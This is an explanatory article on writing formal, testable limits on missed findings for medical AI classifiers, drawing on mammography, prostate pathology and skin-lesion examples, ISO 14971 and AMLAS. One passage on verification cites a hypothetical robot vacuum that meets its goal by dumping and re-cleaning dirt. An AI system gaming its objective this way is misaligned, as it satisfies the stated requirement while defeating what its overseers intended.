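# Formal specification of safety properties for medical AI classifiers

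## Diagnostic classifiers, missed findings and formal specifications

A medical AI classifier is a model that turns an image or a patient record into a score, then uses a threshold to turn the score into a label such as "benign" or "suspicious for cancer". A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour and its assumptions that is exact enough to prove, test or refute. For a skin lesion classifier, it might set an upper limit on the share of melanomas labelled benign. Such specifications combine medicine's long-standing practice of judging diagnostic tests by their error rates with formal methods, which are computer science techniques for stating mathematically what a program or circuit must do and then proving that it does it.

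For most of these classifiers' history, a doctor also looked at every image. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports some screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) as normal without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, describes it as the first clearance of its kind for breast screening. When nobody rereads the images reported as normal, patient safety depends on how often the software misses a cancer, so someone has to specify the maximum acceptable miss rate.

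### From image to score to label

The classifier computes a score for each image, which is higher for images that resemble the diseased cases in its training data. It reports a finding when the score is at or above a set value, called the decision threshold.

Checking the classifier's label requires a reference standard, the procedure that determines whether a case has the finding. For cancer this is usually histology (examination of tissue under a microscope) or a period of follow-up. A miss, or false negative, is a case that has the finding by the reference standard but that the classifier reports as negative. A false alarm, or false positive, is the opposite error. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that the classifier correctly reports as positive, and the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that the classifier correctly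 reports as negative.

These rates depend on the same threshold. If $F_D(t)$ is the share of diseased cases that score below a threshold $t$, and $F_N(t)$ is the same share among non-diseased cases, then the miss rate is $F_D(t)$ and the specificity is $F_N(t)$. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) write this relation in terms of true and false positives in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. Neither quantity can fall as $t$ rises, so raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier to another point on this curve, and improving the curve itself takes a better model.

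Norwegian screening data illustrate the tradeoff between avoiding recalls and missing cancers. Larsen and colleagues took 122,969 past mammograms and simulated what would have happened if software had removed the least suspicious ones before any radiologist saw them. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the results. Without the software, radiologists recalled about 320 women per 10,000 examinations for further tests and found 61 cancers. With 30% of examinations removed, they would have recalled 260 women and found 60 cancers; with 50% removed, 210 and 58; with 70% removed, 120 and 53. Removing the first 30% would therefore have avoided 60 recalls and missed about one cancer, while going from 50% to 70% would have avoided another 90 recalls and missed about five more cancers.

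### Sixty cancers in ten thousand people

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The prevalence, or the share of cases with the finding, is 0.6%, close to the 0.7% in a large US dataset that Fan and colleagues also examined.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a finding | 57 | 2,982 | 3,039 |
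| Classifier reports negative | 3 | 6,958 | 6,961 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The classifier misses three cancers. Its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cases reported negative that are truly negative, is 6,958 out of 6,961, or about 99.96%. This is less impressive than it looks, because reporting every case as negative without examining any images would give an NPV of 9,940 out of 10,000, or 99.4%.

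The reason is visible in a formula that Fan and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{NPV} = \frac{Q}{\rho + Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{1-\text{prevalence}}{\text{prevalence}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{miss rate}}{\text{specificity}}$$

Here $Q$ is about 166 and $\rho$ is about 0.07. A classifier that guessed at random would have $\rho = 1$, and adding 1 instead of 0.07 to 166 barely changes the NPV. When a disease is rare, its rarity accounts for almost all of the NPV. If sensitivity dropped to 50%, the classifier would miss 30 cancers instead of three, and its NPV would still be about 99.6%.

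In a clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, the same classifier's NPV falls to about 99.2%, and it misses 50 cancers per 10,000 patients instead of three. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* makes the general point that prevalence determines the absolute number of missed cases whatever the sensitivity and specificity.

That calculation held sensitivity and specificity constant, but for a classifier it is more prudent to assume that they vary. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the two as generally considered stable for a given test. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, describes it as well established that they are not fixed properties of a test, because errors vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A lump that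 a patient can feel is usually easier to detect than a tumour a few millimetres across, so sensitivity measured among people with symptoms may overstate a device's sensitivity in screening.

The figure of 60 cancers also depends on the reference standard. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) describes a device set to a target sensitivity of 99%. The same device's measured sensitivity fell when the researchers counted cancers over a longer follow-up period, because more cancers surfaced between screening rounds. Many of those tumours may not have been visible on the original image.

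A weak reference standard can hide a classifier's missed findings. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, discusses labels that experts produced by reading the same X-rays as the software. Such labels can have a sensitivity of only 0.27 against histopathology. At that sensitivity, a classifier that matched the labels perfectly would score 100% in its study while missing nearly three quarters of the disease.

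### Second reader, triage and rule-out

How a missed finding affects a patient depends on who looks at the image afterwards. In the example with three missed cancers, suppose a radiologist also reads the images and, working alone, would find 54 of the 60 cancers. That sensitivity of 90% is about what Fan and colleagues report for single readers at a US centre.

A classifier used as a second reader works alongside the radiologist, who still examines every image. Older software of this kind marks regions for the radiologist to inspect, and newer software also rates how suspicious they are. If a flag from either the radiologist or the classifier is enough to send the patient for more tests, the pair misses a cancer only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens to 5% of 10% of the 60 cancers, or 0.3 on average. Even if the radiologist misses all three cancers that the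 classifier misses, the pair misses three, compared with six for the radiologist alone. A miss by the classifier therefore leaves the patient no worse off than with the radiologist alone, provided the radiologist reads just as carefully when the software has flagged nothing. Examining the model cannot verify this condition, because it depends on human behaviour.

A triage device changes the order in which scans are read. Aidoc (2026) announced US clearance for software that flags urgent findings on abdominal CT scans, which emergency departments typically read in order of arrival. The company reports a mean sensitivity of 97% across 11 newly cleared conditions. A radiologist eventually reads the scans the software misses, so the harm is delay. These patients can wait longer than they would have without the software, because flagged cases are read first. An extra hour does not matter for a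 slow-growing tumour but may matter a great deal for internal bleeding.

An autonomous rule-out device removes the cases it classifies as negative from the radiologist's queue, so a cancer goes undetected if either the classifier or the radiologist misses it. If the classifier detects 95% of cancers, the radiologist detects 90%, and their errors are independent, together they find about 51 of the 60 cancers, and the device adds 2.7 missed cancers to the radiologist's six. If the classifier's three misses are all among the six that the radiologist would have missed anyway, the device adds none. This is why Mastrianni and colleagues find that a rule-out arrangement performs better when the software's and radiologist's scores are more closely correlated on diseased cases, while an arrangement that acts on either party's positive benefits when they disagree. The classifier's miss rate alone is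 therefore not enough to determine how many patients a rule-out device will harm.

Rule-out has benefits to weigh against this. In *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography*, the device reduced biopsies with negative results by 7.4%. Across three datasets, it missed two cancers that the ordinary workflow had caught.

Vara's certified mode belongs to this third role, although the company calls it "autonomous triage". At least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Constantin points out that Vara's headline study, which covered 461,818 women, tested a different mode of use. Radiologists were reading the images in that study, so it provides only indirect evidence about what happens when they stop. Mastrianni and colleagues note that a single radiologist is the standard of care in the United States,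 and that a patient whom the software clears there might have no human reader at all. The gap between the evidence and actual use would therefore be wider there than in most European programmes, which start with two readers.

The threshold also depends on the classifier's role. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* considers software that grades examinations up to a score of 10. Directly recalling every woman with that score would produce a recall rate of around 10%, two to four times the programme's usual rate. The same cut-off might still work well for choosing which cases two radiologists should discuss.

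### System, environment and property

Formal methods provide a template for writing this down. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) sets out three inputs to verification: a model of the system $S$, a model of its environment $E$, and the property $\Phi$ that the system must have. A verifier, typically a program that searches for a proof, then checks whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$. If it finds that $S$ does not, it usually returns a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) writes the condition to be checked as $S \parallel E \models \varphi$, where $\parallel$ means "operating together with", $\models$ means "satisfies" and $\varphi$ is the property.

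For a mammography classifier, $S$ includes the neural network, the software that prepares the image, and the decision threshold. The threshold is included because changing it changes the network's miss rate. In a rule-out workflow, $S$ may also have to include the radiologist.

The environment covers the people, the scanners and the clinical setting. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers write $E$ out to make their assumptions explicit. Vara's certified mode is for organised population screening and excludes patients with symptoms, which is in effect an environmental assumption. The property might be a 5% ceiling on the miss rate, but this must be defined much more precisely before anyone can test it. A verifier can prove some properties from the network itself, but a miss rate is a fact about a population, so the evidence for it has to come from labelled cases.

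The simpler requirement, that the classifier recognise cancer, is hard to formalise because nobody can list the arrangements of pixel values that amount to cancer. Radiologists recognise it by a trained perception that no one has reduced to rules. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues judge that a formal specification of such perceptual tasks is very hard, if not impossible, to write. Cancer is also a fact about tissue, and a breast with a tumour and a breast without one can produce images that look the same.

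Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry avoid this difficulty by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. In their example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from any other object while it moves, which can be specified without defining what a pedestrian looks like. The medical counterpart is a limit on errors counted against the reference standard, which uses the pathologist's findings instead of a definition of what cancer looks like.

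The analogy is weak in one respect, because a car can measure its distance from an obstacle immediately, but it may take a year or two to learn whether a mammogram was classified correctly. Fan and colleagues observe that patients who are not recalled usually have no follow-up examination, so for many women the answer is never known.

### Verification and validation

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) distinguishes verification from validation, which it calls validity. Verification concerns whether the system meets its formal specification ("Did I build the system right?"), while validity concerns whether that specification was the right one to meet ("Did I build the right system?").

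Testing can fail to show whether a classifier has a specified property. The EQUATOR Network's *24. Estimates of accuracy* cites a study of magnetic resonance imaging in which 46 patients had scarring of the lungs. The estimated sensitivity was 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 96%. If a specification had required a sensitivity of at least 85%, the study would have been too small to show whether the scan's true sensitivity met it.

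Even flawless verification gives only a conditional guarantee, of the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". Russell and colleagues identify two ways a system with such a guarantee can still go wrong. The assumptions may be false in practice, as when a hospital uses a screening classifier on patients who arrive with a lump. Or the requirement may be wrong. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

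The vacuum cleaner problem has a medical counterpart in the screening example. Suppose the requirement is an NPV of at least 99%. A program that ignores the image and clears everyone provably meets it as long as prevalence stays below 1%, but misses all 60 cancers.

No proof can rule out a mistake of this kind, because nobody has a formal definition of "good for patients" against which to check the requirement. Validation therefore relies on clinical judgement and studies of health outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* states that even if software achieved better sensitivity and specificity than radiologists, its effect on deaths from breast cancer would remain unknown without prospective studies designed to measure it.

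## From a clinical hazard to a requirement on the model

A 5% ceiling on the miss rate needs a justification, which for medical devices should come from risk management. Manufacturers follow ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its current edition, *Medical devices* (2019), covers software as well as physical equipment, and ISO confirmed it in March 2025. The standard uses separate terms for a device's mistake and the injury that may follow.

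### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

ISO defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. For a mammography classifier that clears images without a human reader, the hazard is a negative report on a woman who has cancer. The hazardous situation begins when nobody corrects the report and she goes home reassured. The harm is any damage the tumour does before someone finds it. There may be none, or a cancer that a small operation could have treated may become incurable.

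Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who led the working group responsible for the standard, splits the probability into two factors:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2$$

$P_1$ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and $P_2$ is the probability that it then leads to harm. The split is optional, but it suits a classifier well. $P_1$ is the probability that the patient has the disease, the classifier misses it and nobody else notices, while $P_2$ depends mostly on how fast the disease progresses.

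A missed cancer can cause one patient a few weeks of anxiety and lead to another's death. Van Vroonhoven advises manufacturers to assess such outcomes as separate risks, because a milder harm may be common enough to be the larger risk. Many manufacturers place each risk on a chart of probability against severity, and mark some cells as negligible and others as unacceptable. The manufacturer decides where those boundaries lie. ISO requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set acceptable levels, so a limit such as 5% can't be taken from the standard.

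Risk control means reducing risks to specified levels or keeping them there, and the miss-rate limit is one of those levels, restated for the model. Van Vroonhoven gives an order of preference for risk controls: make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, then provide information for safety, meaning warnings and training. Inherent safety is hard to achieve for a classifier whose scores for diseased and healthy patients overlap, because it cannot clear a useful number of people without some chance of clearing a sick one. A second reader is a protective measure, and a training session on the tumours the software tends to miss is information for safety.

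### AMLAS and its NHS supplement

ISO 14971 applies to medical devices from scalpels to software, and it has no method for turning a tolerable risk into a numerical requirement on a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, offers one. Its six stages run from defining the scope to deployment, and the first two set the requirement on the model.

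Stage one starts from the safety requirements on the whole system and descriptions of its surroundings and parts. From these, the developers work out what the machine learning component must do, without yet mentioning machine learning metrics. In breast screening, this might be "the software shall not cause the programme to find fewer cancers than it finds with two readers". In stage two, they translate that requirement into quantities they can measure on a model. These always include performance, such as true and false positive rates, and robustness, meaning that performance does not drop across different patients or scanners.

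Human checking affects the calculation at both stages. If a clinician independently checks each result, the requirement on the model can be less strict. Hawkins and colleagues add that developers must allow for automation bias, the tendency of people to go along with a machine's answer. They suggest taking the level of acceptable risk from an existing system's performance, a standard or stakeholders' views. AMLAS does not generate that level, and its safety argument includes the explicit assumption that the system requirements are already correct.

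*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed example of this translation, from driving. The developers first decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs along those miles to get a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera photographs each sign many times, so they then work out how many frames the detector must get right for the car to stop in time. The resulting requirement is that the detector correctly detects the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres of it.

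The last step of that example is less convincing because it replaces the 95% figure with a minimum of 0.90 on mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. A detector could locate signs more accurately but miss more of them and still get the same score. Paterson and colleagues do ask for evidence that the score satisfies each original requirement, and they list defining precise safety metrics among the open questions.

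Companies may not derive model requirements from clinical hazards at all. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) held workshops with two health AI manufacturers. One made a second reader for mammograms, and the other predicted who would need unplanned hospital care. Both understood that a false negative could hurt a patient, but neither explicitly passed system safety requirements down to its model. The company predicting hospital care wanted no false negatives associated with extreme events such as death, and an area under the ROC curve above 0.80. That area summarises performance across every threshold, so it doesn't limit the miss rate at the threshold the company uses. The sample is only two companies, and staff from manufacturers co-wrote the paper, but the habit of treating a good metric as proof of safety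 is familiar.

England's National Health Service (NHS) addresses that habit in *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (last edited in February 2023). The supplement warns that high performance does not equal safe performance, mainly because of rare conditions. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 cancers, 20 of them of a rare type, and a classifier misses all 20 and 10 of the others. Its sensitivity is 97%, but it is useless to anyone with the rare type. Manufacturers therefore have to justify each metric clinically and will usually need several.

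The supplement also specifies that clinicians should describe the clinical pathway, help set the scope and write the requirements, check the data, and judge whether the installed tool meets its requirements in practice. Engineers alone are unlikely to know, for example, that a particular clinic sends negative cases home without a follow-up appointment.

### The Paige prostate safety case

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to a product in use. Paige's software examines digitised slides of prostate biopsies. One module labels each slide benign or suspicious for cancer, marks the most suspicious spot and overlays a map of suspicious tissue. Another module grades the tumour on the Gleason scale, which describes how abnormal the glands look. Three NHS trusts were trying out the software, and the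 analysis concentrates on one trust. Two members of the research team worked for Paige at the time.

The first step was to map the workflow. A clinician takes the biopsy, the laboratory prepares and scans the slides, and the software analyses the slides that have the standard stain. A pathologist reviews the slides, can click a button to reveal the software's output, and makes the final diagnosis. The grading module runs only on slides that the detection module has flagged, so a false negative in detection also leaves the slide without a grade.

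The team then applied five guide words to each step of the workflow: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For each word, they considered what it would mean for the output to deviate in that way. "Early" had no practical meaning for this software, but they identified eight hazards using the other four words.

| Guide word | Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
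| Omission | False negative on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Commission | False positive on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Incorrect | Cancer flagged, but the marked spot is benign | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Incorrect | Cancer flagged, but the map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | Cancer flagged, but the map also covers benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
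| Incorrect | Cancer flagged, but the map covers only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | Cancer flagged, but the grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late | Delayed output | Low | Negligible | Minor |

"Significant" severity means death or permanent harm, and "low" probability means unlikely, rare or remote. On the team's chart, that combination is a moderate risk, which a hospital may accept without further mitigation if it can show that the benefits outweigh the risk. The team judged all eight risks acceptable with the existing controls.

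Jia and colleagues rated the probability that the software errs, whereas ISO 14971's definition of risk uses the probability of harm. They reason that clinicians are very good at stopping errors from reaching patients, so it is more useful to understand the software's own behaviour. For false negatives this leans towards caution, since only some errors end in harm. However, the ratings account for clinicians unevenly. Human backup lowers the severity of a delayed output to negligible, because the pathologist can carry on without the software, but it does not lower the probability of a false negative.

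The rating for a misplaced marker is also debatable. In an earlier study of the software, a pathologist correctly called a slide cancerous, then changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing that the marked spot was benign. The tissue map did not exist then, and the team regards it as an effective control. They say they would raise the severity if pathologists came to rely on the marker and stopped searching the rest of the slide.

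A false negative could result from a model error or from a mix-up between slides and patients. The hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to Paige, which created a new opportunity for mix-ups, so its IT staff generated a unique link to each patient's results. Even a perfect model would not prevent mix-ups. If a hospital can tolerate a certain number of missed cancers, the limit on those caused by the model has to be lower than that number to leave room for those caused by mix-ups.

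The team set this out as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The top claim is that sufficient controls are in place. Claims about each group of hazards sit below it, and claims about individual causes sit below those. The published version leaves the lowest claims undeveloped, for the hospital's safety team and the wider evaluation to support with data. Jia and colleagues had no measured frequencies for the hazards. They observed that false positives were more likely than false negatives, but both rate as "low" on a three-step scale. Such a scale can help a team set priorities, but it is too coarse to distinguish a 1% miss rate from a 5% one.

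### Missed slides and missed patients

The first hazard in the table concerns a single slide, but each patient has many. Clinicians take several samples from different parts of the prostate. In the hospital that Jia and colleagues studied, the laboratory cuts three sections from each block of tissue and mounts them on two slides. The pathologist reports on each sampled site and then combines these findings into one diagnosis. If the software misses cancer on one slide but flags it on another, the patient still enters the cancer pathway.

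Having more than one cancerous slide protects a patient less if the software tends to miss those slides together. If the software misses 5% of cancerous slides and its misses are independent, it will miss both slides of a man who has two 0.25% of the time. But if both slides come from the same block and show the same faint cluster of glands, the software may miss both or neither, and the chance of missing both would then be 5%.

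The patient-level miss rate can even be higher than the slide-level rate. Suppose that of 100 men with cancer, 50 have one cancerous slide each and 50 have nine each, for a total of 500 slides. If the software misses 10 of the 50 single slides and 15 of the other 450, its slide-level miss rate is 25 out of 500, or 5%. But it misses at least 10% of the patients, because for 10 men it misses their only cancerous slide. The slide-level rate is lower because men with widespread cancer contribute most of the slides and are the easiest to diagnose. This pattern is plausible, since Jia and colleagues cite a study in which another model missed some small cancers made up of only a few glands.

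A missed slide can also matter when the cancer diagnosis is correct. This hospital reports the highest Gleason score found in any specimen, so if the software and the pathologist both overlook the slide with the most aggressive tumour, the patient's treatment may be too mild. A requirement on the miss rate therefore has to state whether it counts slides or patients, and a limit meant to protect patients should count patients.

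### A miss budget

Van Vroonhoven's two factors can be expanded into a formula that connects the miss rate to the number of people harmed:

$$H = N \times \pi \times m \times (1-c) \times d$$

$N$ is the number of patients, $\pi$ the prevalence and $m$ the miss rate per patient. Someone catches a share $c$ of the missed cases in time to prevent harm, and the delay does harm in a share $d$ of the rest. Per patient, $P_1$ is $\pi m(1-c)$ and $P_2$ is $d$.

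Suppose 10,000 people attend and 100 of them (1%) have cancer. A 5% miss rate leaves five cancers undetected. If colleagues or later tests catch 60% of those in time, two remain. If delay harms half of the remaining patients, the expected result is one harmed patient. The 60% and the half are illustrative assumptions.

To derive a requirement, a manufacturer or hospital starts from the harm it will accept and solves for the miss rate:

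$$m_{\max} = \frac{H_{\max}}{N \times \pi \times (1-c) \times d}$$

With a maximum of one harm per 10,000 patients, the limit is 1 divided by 20, or 5%. Patients are easy to count, and a programme can usually estimate prevalence from its own records. The other two inputs are much harder to measure, and the limit depends heavily on them. The table gives the highest acceptable miss rate for the same maximum harm.

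| Missed cases caught in time | Delay harms 25% of the rest | Delay harms 50% | Delay harms 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The limits differ by a factor of nine, although none of these assumptions is unreasonable. A team that cannot defend any of them can assume that nobody catches a miss and that every miss does harm. The limit is then 1%, five times stricter than in the worked example. It depends only on things the team can measure, but meeting it causes more false alarms.

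The team should average the expected harm and then solve for the miss rate, rather than average the limits in the table. Suppose the share of missed cases caught in time is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, and delay harms half of the rest. The two limits are 10% and 3.3%, which average 6.7%. At that miss rate, the expected harm is 0.67 patients in the first case and two in the second, and the average of 1.33 exceeds the budget. Averaging the harm first gives a limit of 5%.

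Both $c$ and $d$ describe the cancers that this classifier misses, which may differ from cancers in general. If the classifier overlooks the same faint tumours as the radiologist, a second reader will catch few of them. A retrained model might lower the miss rate to 4% but miss more aggressive tumours, so that delay harms 75% of the uncaught cases instead of half. Expected harm would then rise from 1 to 1.2 patients even though the miss rate had fallen.

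The budget also needs a separate limit for each severity of harm, since one death is not equivalent to one extra biopsy. It would be difficult to check by counting injuries, because the counts vary by chance. If the expected rate is one per 10,000 patients, a clinic that sees 10,000 people will record no harm about 37% of the time and three or more cases about 8% of the time.

### A numerical limit in aviation

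Aviation engineers already derive limits for individual components from a limit on the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Regulatory guidance sets the tolerable probability of a failure according to its severity. A malfunction of this warning is classed as minor, so the limit is $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, divides that allowance among the components. The resulting limit for the sign-recognition component is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ failures to confirm a sign per taxi operation.

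The component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six, so it takes seven misses to fail. If every image has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the limit when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. At a rate of 0.1, the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so the component misses about one sign in 20,000 even though the network misses one image in ten.

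The result assumes that misses on different images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that this does not hold for successive video frames. Two slides from one block of tissue pose the same problem. If dirt on a sign makes the network miss it in one frame, the network will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case where it misses all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image means a 10% miss rate per sign, which is 500 times the limit. Pai responds that the assumption serves only to set the requirement, and that engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated images. That defence works if they test the limit per sign directly, not just the limit per image.

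Even with this flaw, the aviation calculation is better grounded than the miss budget. Its starting number comes from regulatory guidance, while ISO 14971 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer. Many of the intermediate quantities are physical, such as a taxiing speed of 30 knots and a detection distance of 85 metres. However, aviation has not solved how to quantify human backup either. The pilot remains the main safeguard against passing a sign. The analysis reflects this in the criticality it assigns to a warning failure, but does not estimate how often pilots notice signs themselves.

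The miss budget represents human backup by the number $c$, which the prostate study does not supply. Jia and colleagues say they could not fully evaluate how well pathologists and software work together, and they expect to lack a robust baseline for pathologists working alone. They also warn that repeated agreement with the software may gradually make pathologists less critical, in which case $c$ would fall. They recommend that hospitals log the software's output alongside each final diagnosis and record the reasons for disagreements. Hospitals could use such a log to measure how often pathologists overrule a false negative, but not to find the cancers that both miss.

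The share harmed by delay is even harder to estimate. No one can ethically assign patients to a missed diagnosis, and simple comparisons of early and late diagnoses are misleading because fast-growing tumours tend to cause symptoms sooner and are also more dangerous. Such evidence can narrow the range of plausible limits but cannot support a choice between 4% and 5%. The specification should therefore list the assumed values of $c$ and $d$ next to the permitted scanners and patient groups, so that a hospital whose pathologists catch only 40% of misses can see that its limit should be 3.3%.

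## Writing a limit on missed findings as a mathematical statement

To test a classifier against a miss budget such as 5%, a team must also decide whose cancers count, what counts as missing one and how strong the evidence must be. Mathematical notation does not settle these points by itself. Lee, Resnick and Zanjirani Farahani's *Formalizing Ethical Design in Prostate Cancer Image Analysis* uses the formal specification language Z to write requirements for software that looks for abnormalities on prostate scans. Its safety requirement includes the lines "AccuracyEnsured = TRUE" and "BiasMinimized = TRUE". The syntax is precise, but it does not define which test results would make either line false, so two engineers could look at the same 30 missed tumours and disagree about whether the software complies.

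A checkable limit has the following form, with one line for each critical category $k$, meaning a group of findings, such as melanoma, whose misses are serious enough to limit separately:

$$P(\text{output is negative} \mid \text{true finding in } k,\ \text{case within intended use}) \le \alpha_k$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and $\alpha_k$ is the highest acceptable miss rate for the category. Each phrase in the formula requires a decision.

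### Decisions behind each term

Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), from the London company Skin Analytics, classifies magnified photographs of skin lesions that family doctors have referred as possible cancers. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports DERM's results at NHS hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. DERM's sensitivity targets were at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and at least 90% for basal cell carcinoma.

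The intended use determines which lesions count towards the limit on misses. DERM's intended use excludes lesions that are ulcerated, too large for the lens, or on the nails, palms or soles. Across the two hospitals, the first version of the software labelled 165 of 173 melanomas as melanoma, or 95.4%. It labelled as benign two other melanomas, which lay beneath the skin and had not changed its surface. Thomas and colleagues counted these two among the rare cancers, and a later review judged them unsuitable for the service. If they counted as melanomas, the figure would be 165 of 175, or 94.3%, which is below the target. Leaving them out is medically sensible, because a photograph of the surface cannot show them. But any classifier could meet its target if lesions could be excluded after a miss, so a specification should allow only exclusions that staff can apply before they see the output.

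Excluding cases, even for good reasons, narrows the population that a miss rate describes. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) objected in a commentary that DERM had not assessed 24.7% of the 14,500 cases, and that leaving out ambiguous ones could bias the results. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) listed the reasons for exclusion in *Response*, including 786 lesions that were too large and 693 that were open or ulcerated. The excluded patients went to a dermatologist, but the measured sensitivity describes only the remaining three quarters or so of referrals.

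Missed findings may be counted per image, per lesion or per patient. *Controlling False Positive/Negative Rates for Deep-Learning-Based Prostate Cancer Detection* (2021) counts a tumour on a scan as found if the area shared by the software's box and the true box is at least 0.2 of the total area the two boxes cover. True negatives are undefined at this level, so the paper reports false alarms per image slice instead of specificity. In *Statistical Management of the False Discovery Rate in Medical Instance Segmentation* (2025), the "false negative rate" is the share of the tumour region that the software fails to outline. Software that leaves out 5% of every tumour and software that misses one tumour in 20 entirely would both average 5%, but only the second would leave some patients' cancers undetected.

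Whether a finding counts as true depends on the reference standard. In the DERM study, histology confirmed the cancers, but a dermatologist's opinion was enough for a benign diagnosis. If the software and the dermatologist both dismissed a melanoma, the study counted it as a correct negative. In their reply, Thomas and colleagues accept that dermatologists working from images might wrongly dismiss about one cancer in 20.

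Follow-up can reveal some of these cases, so the definition also needs a time limit. For the service as a whole, Thomas and colleagues counted a cancer as missed if the patient returned with the same lesion within six months of discharge. Before the study period, four lesions had gone through the Birmingham pathway twice and were found to be cancerous the second time, but only one of them had returned within six months. As in breast screening, more cases would count as missed with a longer limit.

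Some patients will have no outcome by the deadline. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) corrects for this by giving extra weight to observed events in patients who were likely to drop out of follow-up. The correction works only if the team can predict drop-out accurately.

A limit on missed findings also needs a rule for unreadable images. Suppose that of 100 patients with melanoma, the classifier clears five, flags 75 and returns no result for 20. The miss rate is 5% if the 20 count as safely handed over to a doctor, 6.25% if the team leaves them out, and 25% if they count as misses. The lowest figure is fair where a doctor promptly examines everyone without a result. Under the approved instructions for one such device, MelaFind, dermatologists should carefully re-evaluate "non-evaluable" lesions for biopsy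 (US Food and Drug Administration, 2022). In a clinic that only invites these patients to rebook, 25% may be closer to the truth.

### Wrong labels and wrong actions

DERM chooses among seven labels, and the hospital's pathway assigns an action to each. Some wrong labels are much more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph road sign, which is safer to misread as 30 than as 70. Likewise, if DERM labels a melanoma as a squamous cell carcinoma, the patient still sees a dermatologist, but the patient may go home if DERM labels it benign.

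The two ways of counting gave different results for DERM's second version in Birmingham. It labelled 178 of 180 cancers as cancer. It labelled the other two, both basal cell carcinomas, as Bowen's disease, an early form of squamous cell carcinoma, and still referred them. Its miss rate for cancer was therefore 1.1% by label and zero by action. Thomas and colleagues also calculated that the software referred 87.4% of all cancerous and precancerous lesions.

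For safety, the limit should apply to the action. If $\ell(X)$ is the label for case $X$ and $a$ is the rule that turns labels into actions, the limit becomes

$$P(a(\ell(X)) = \text{discharge} \mid \text{true finding in } k,\ \text{case within intended use}) \le \alpha_k$$

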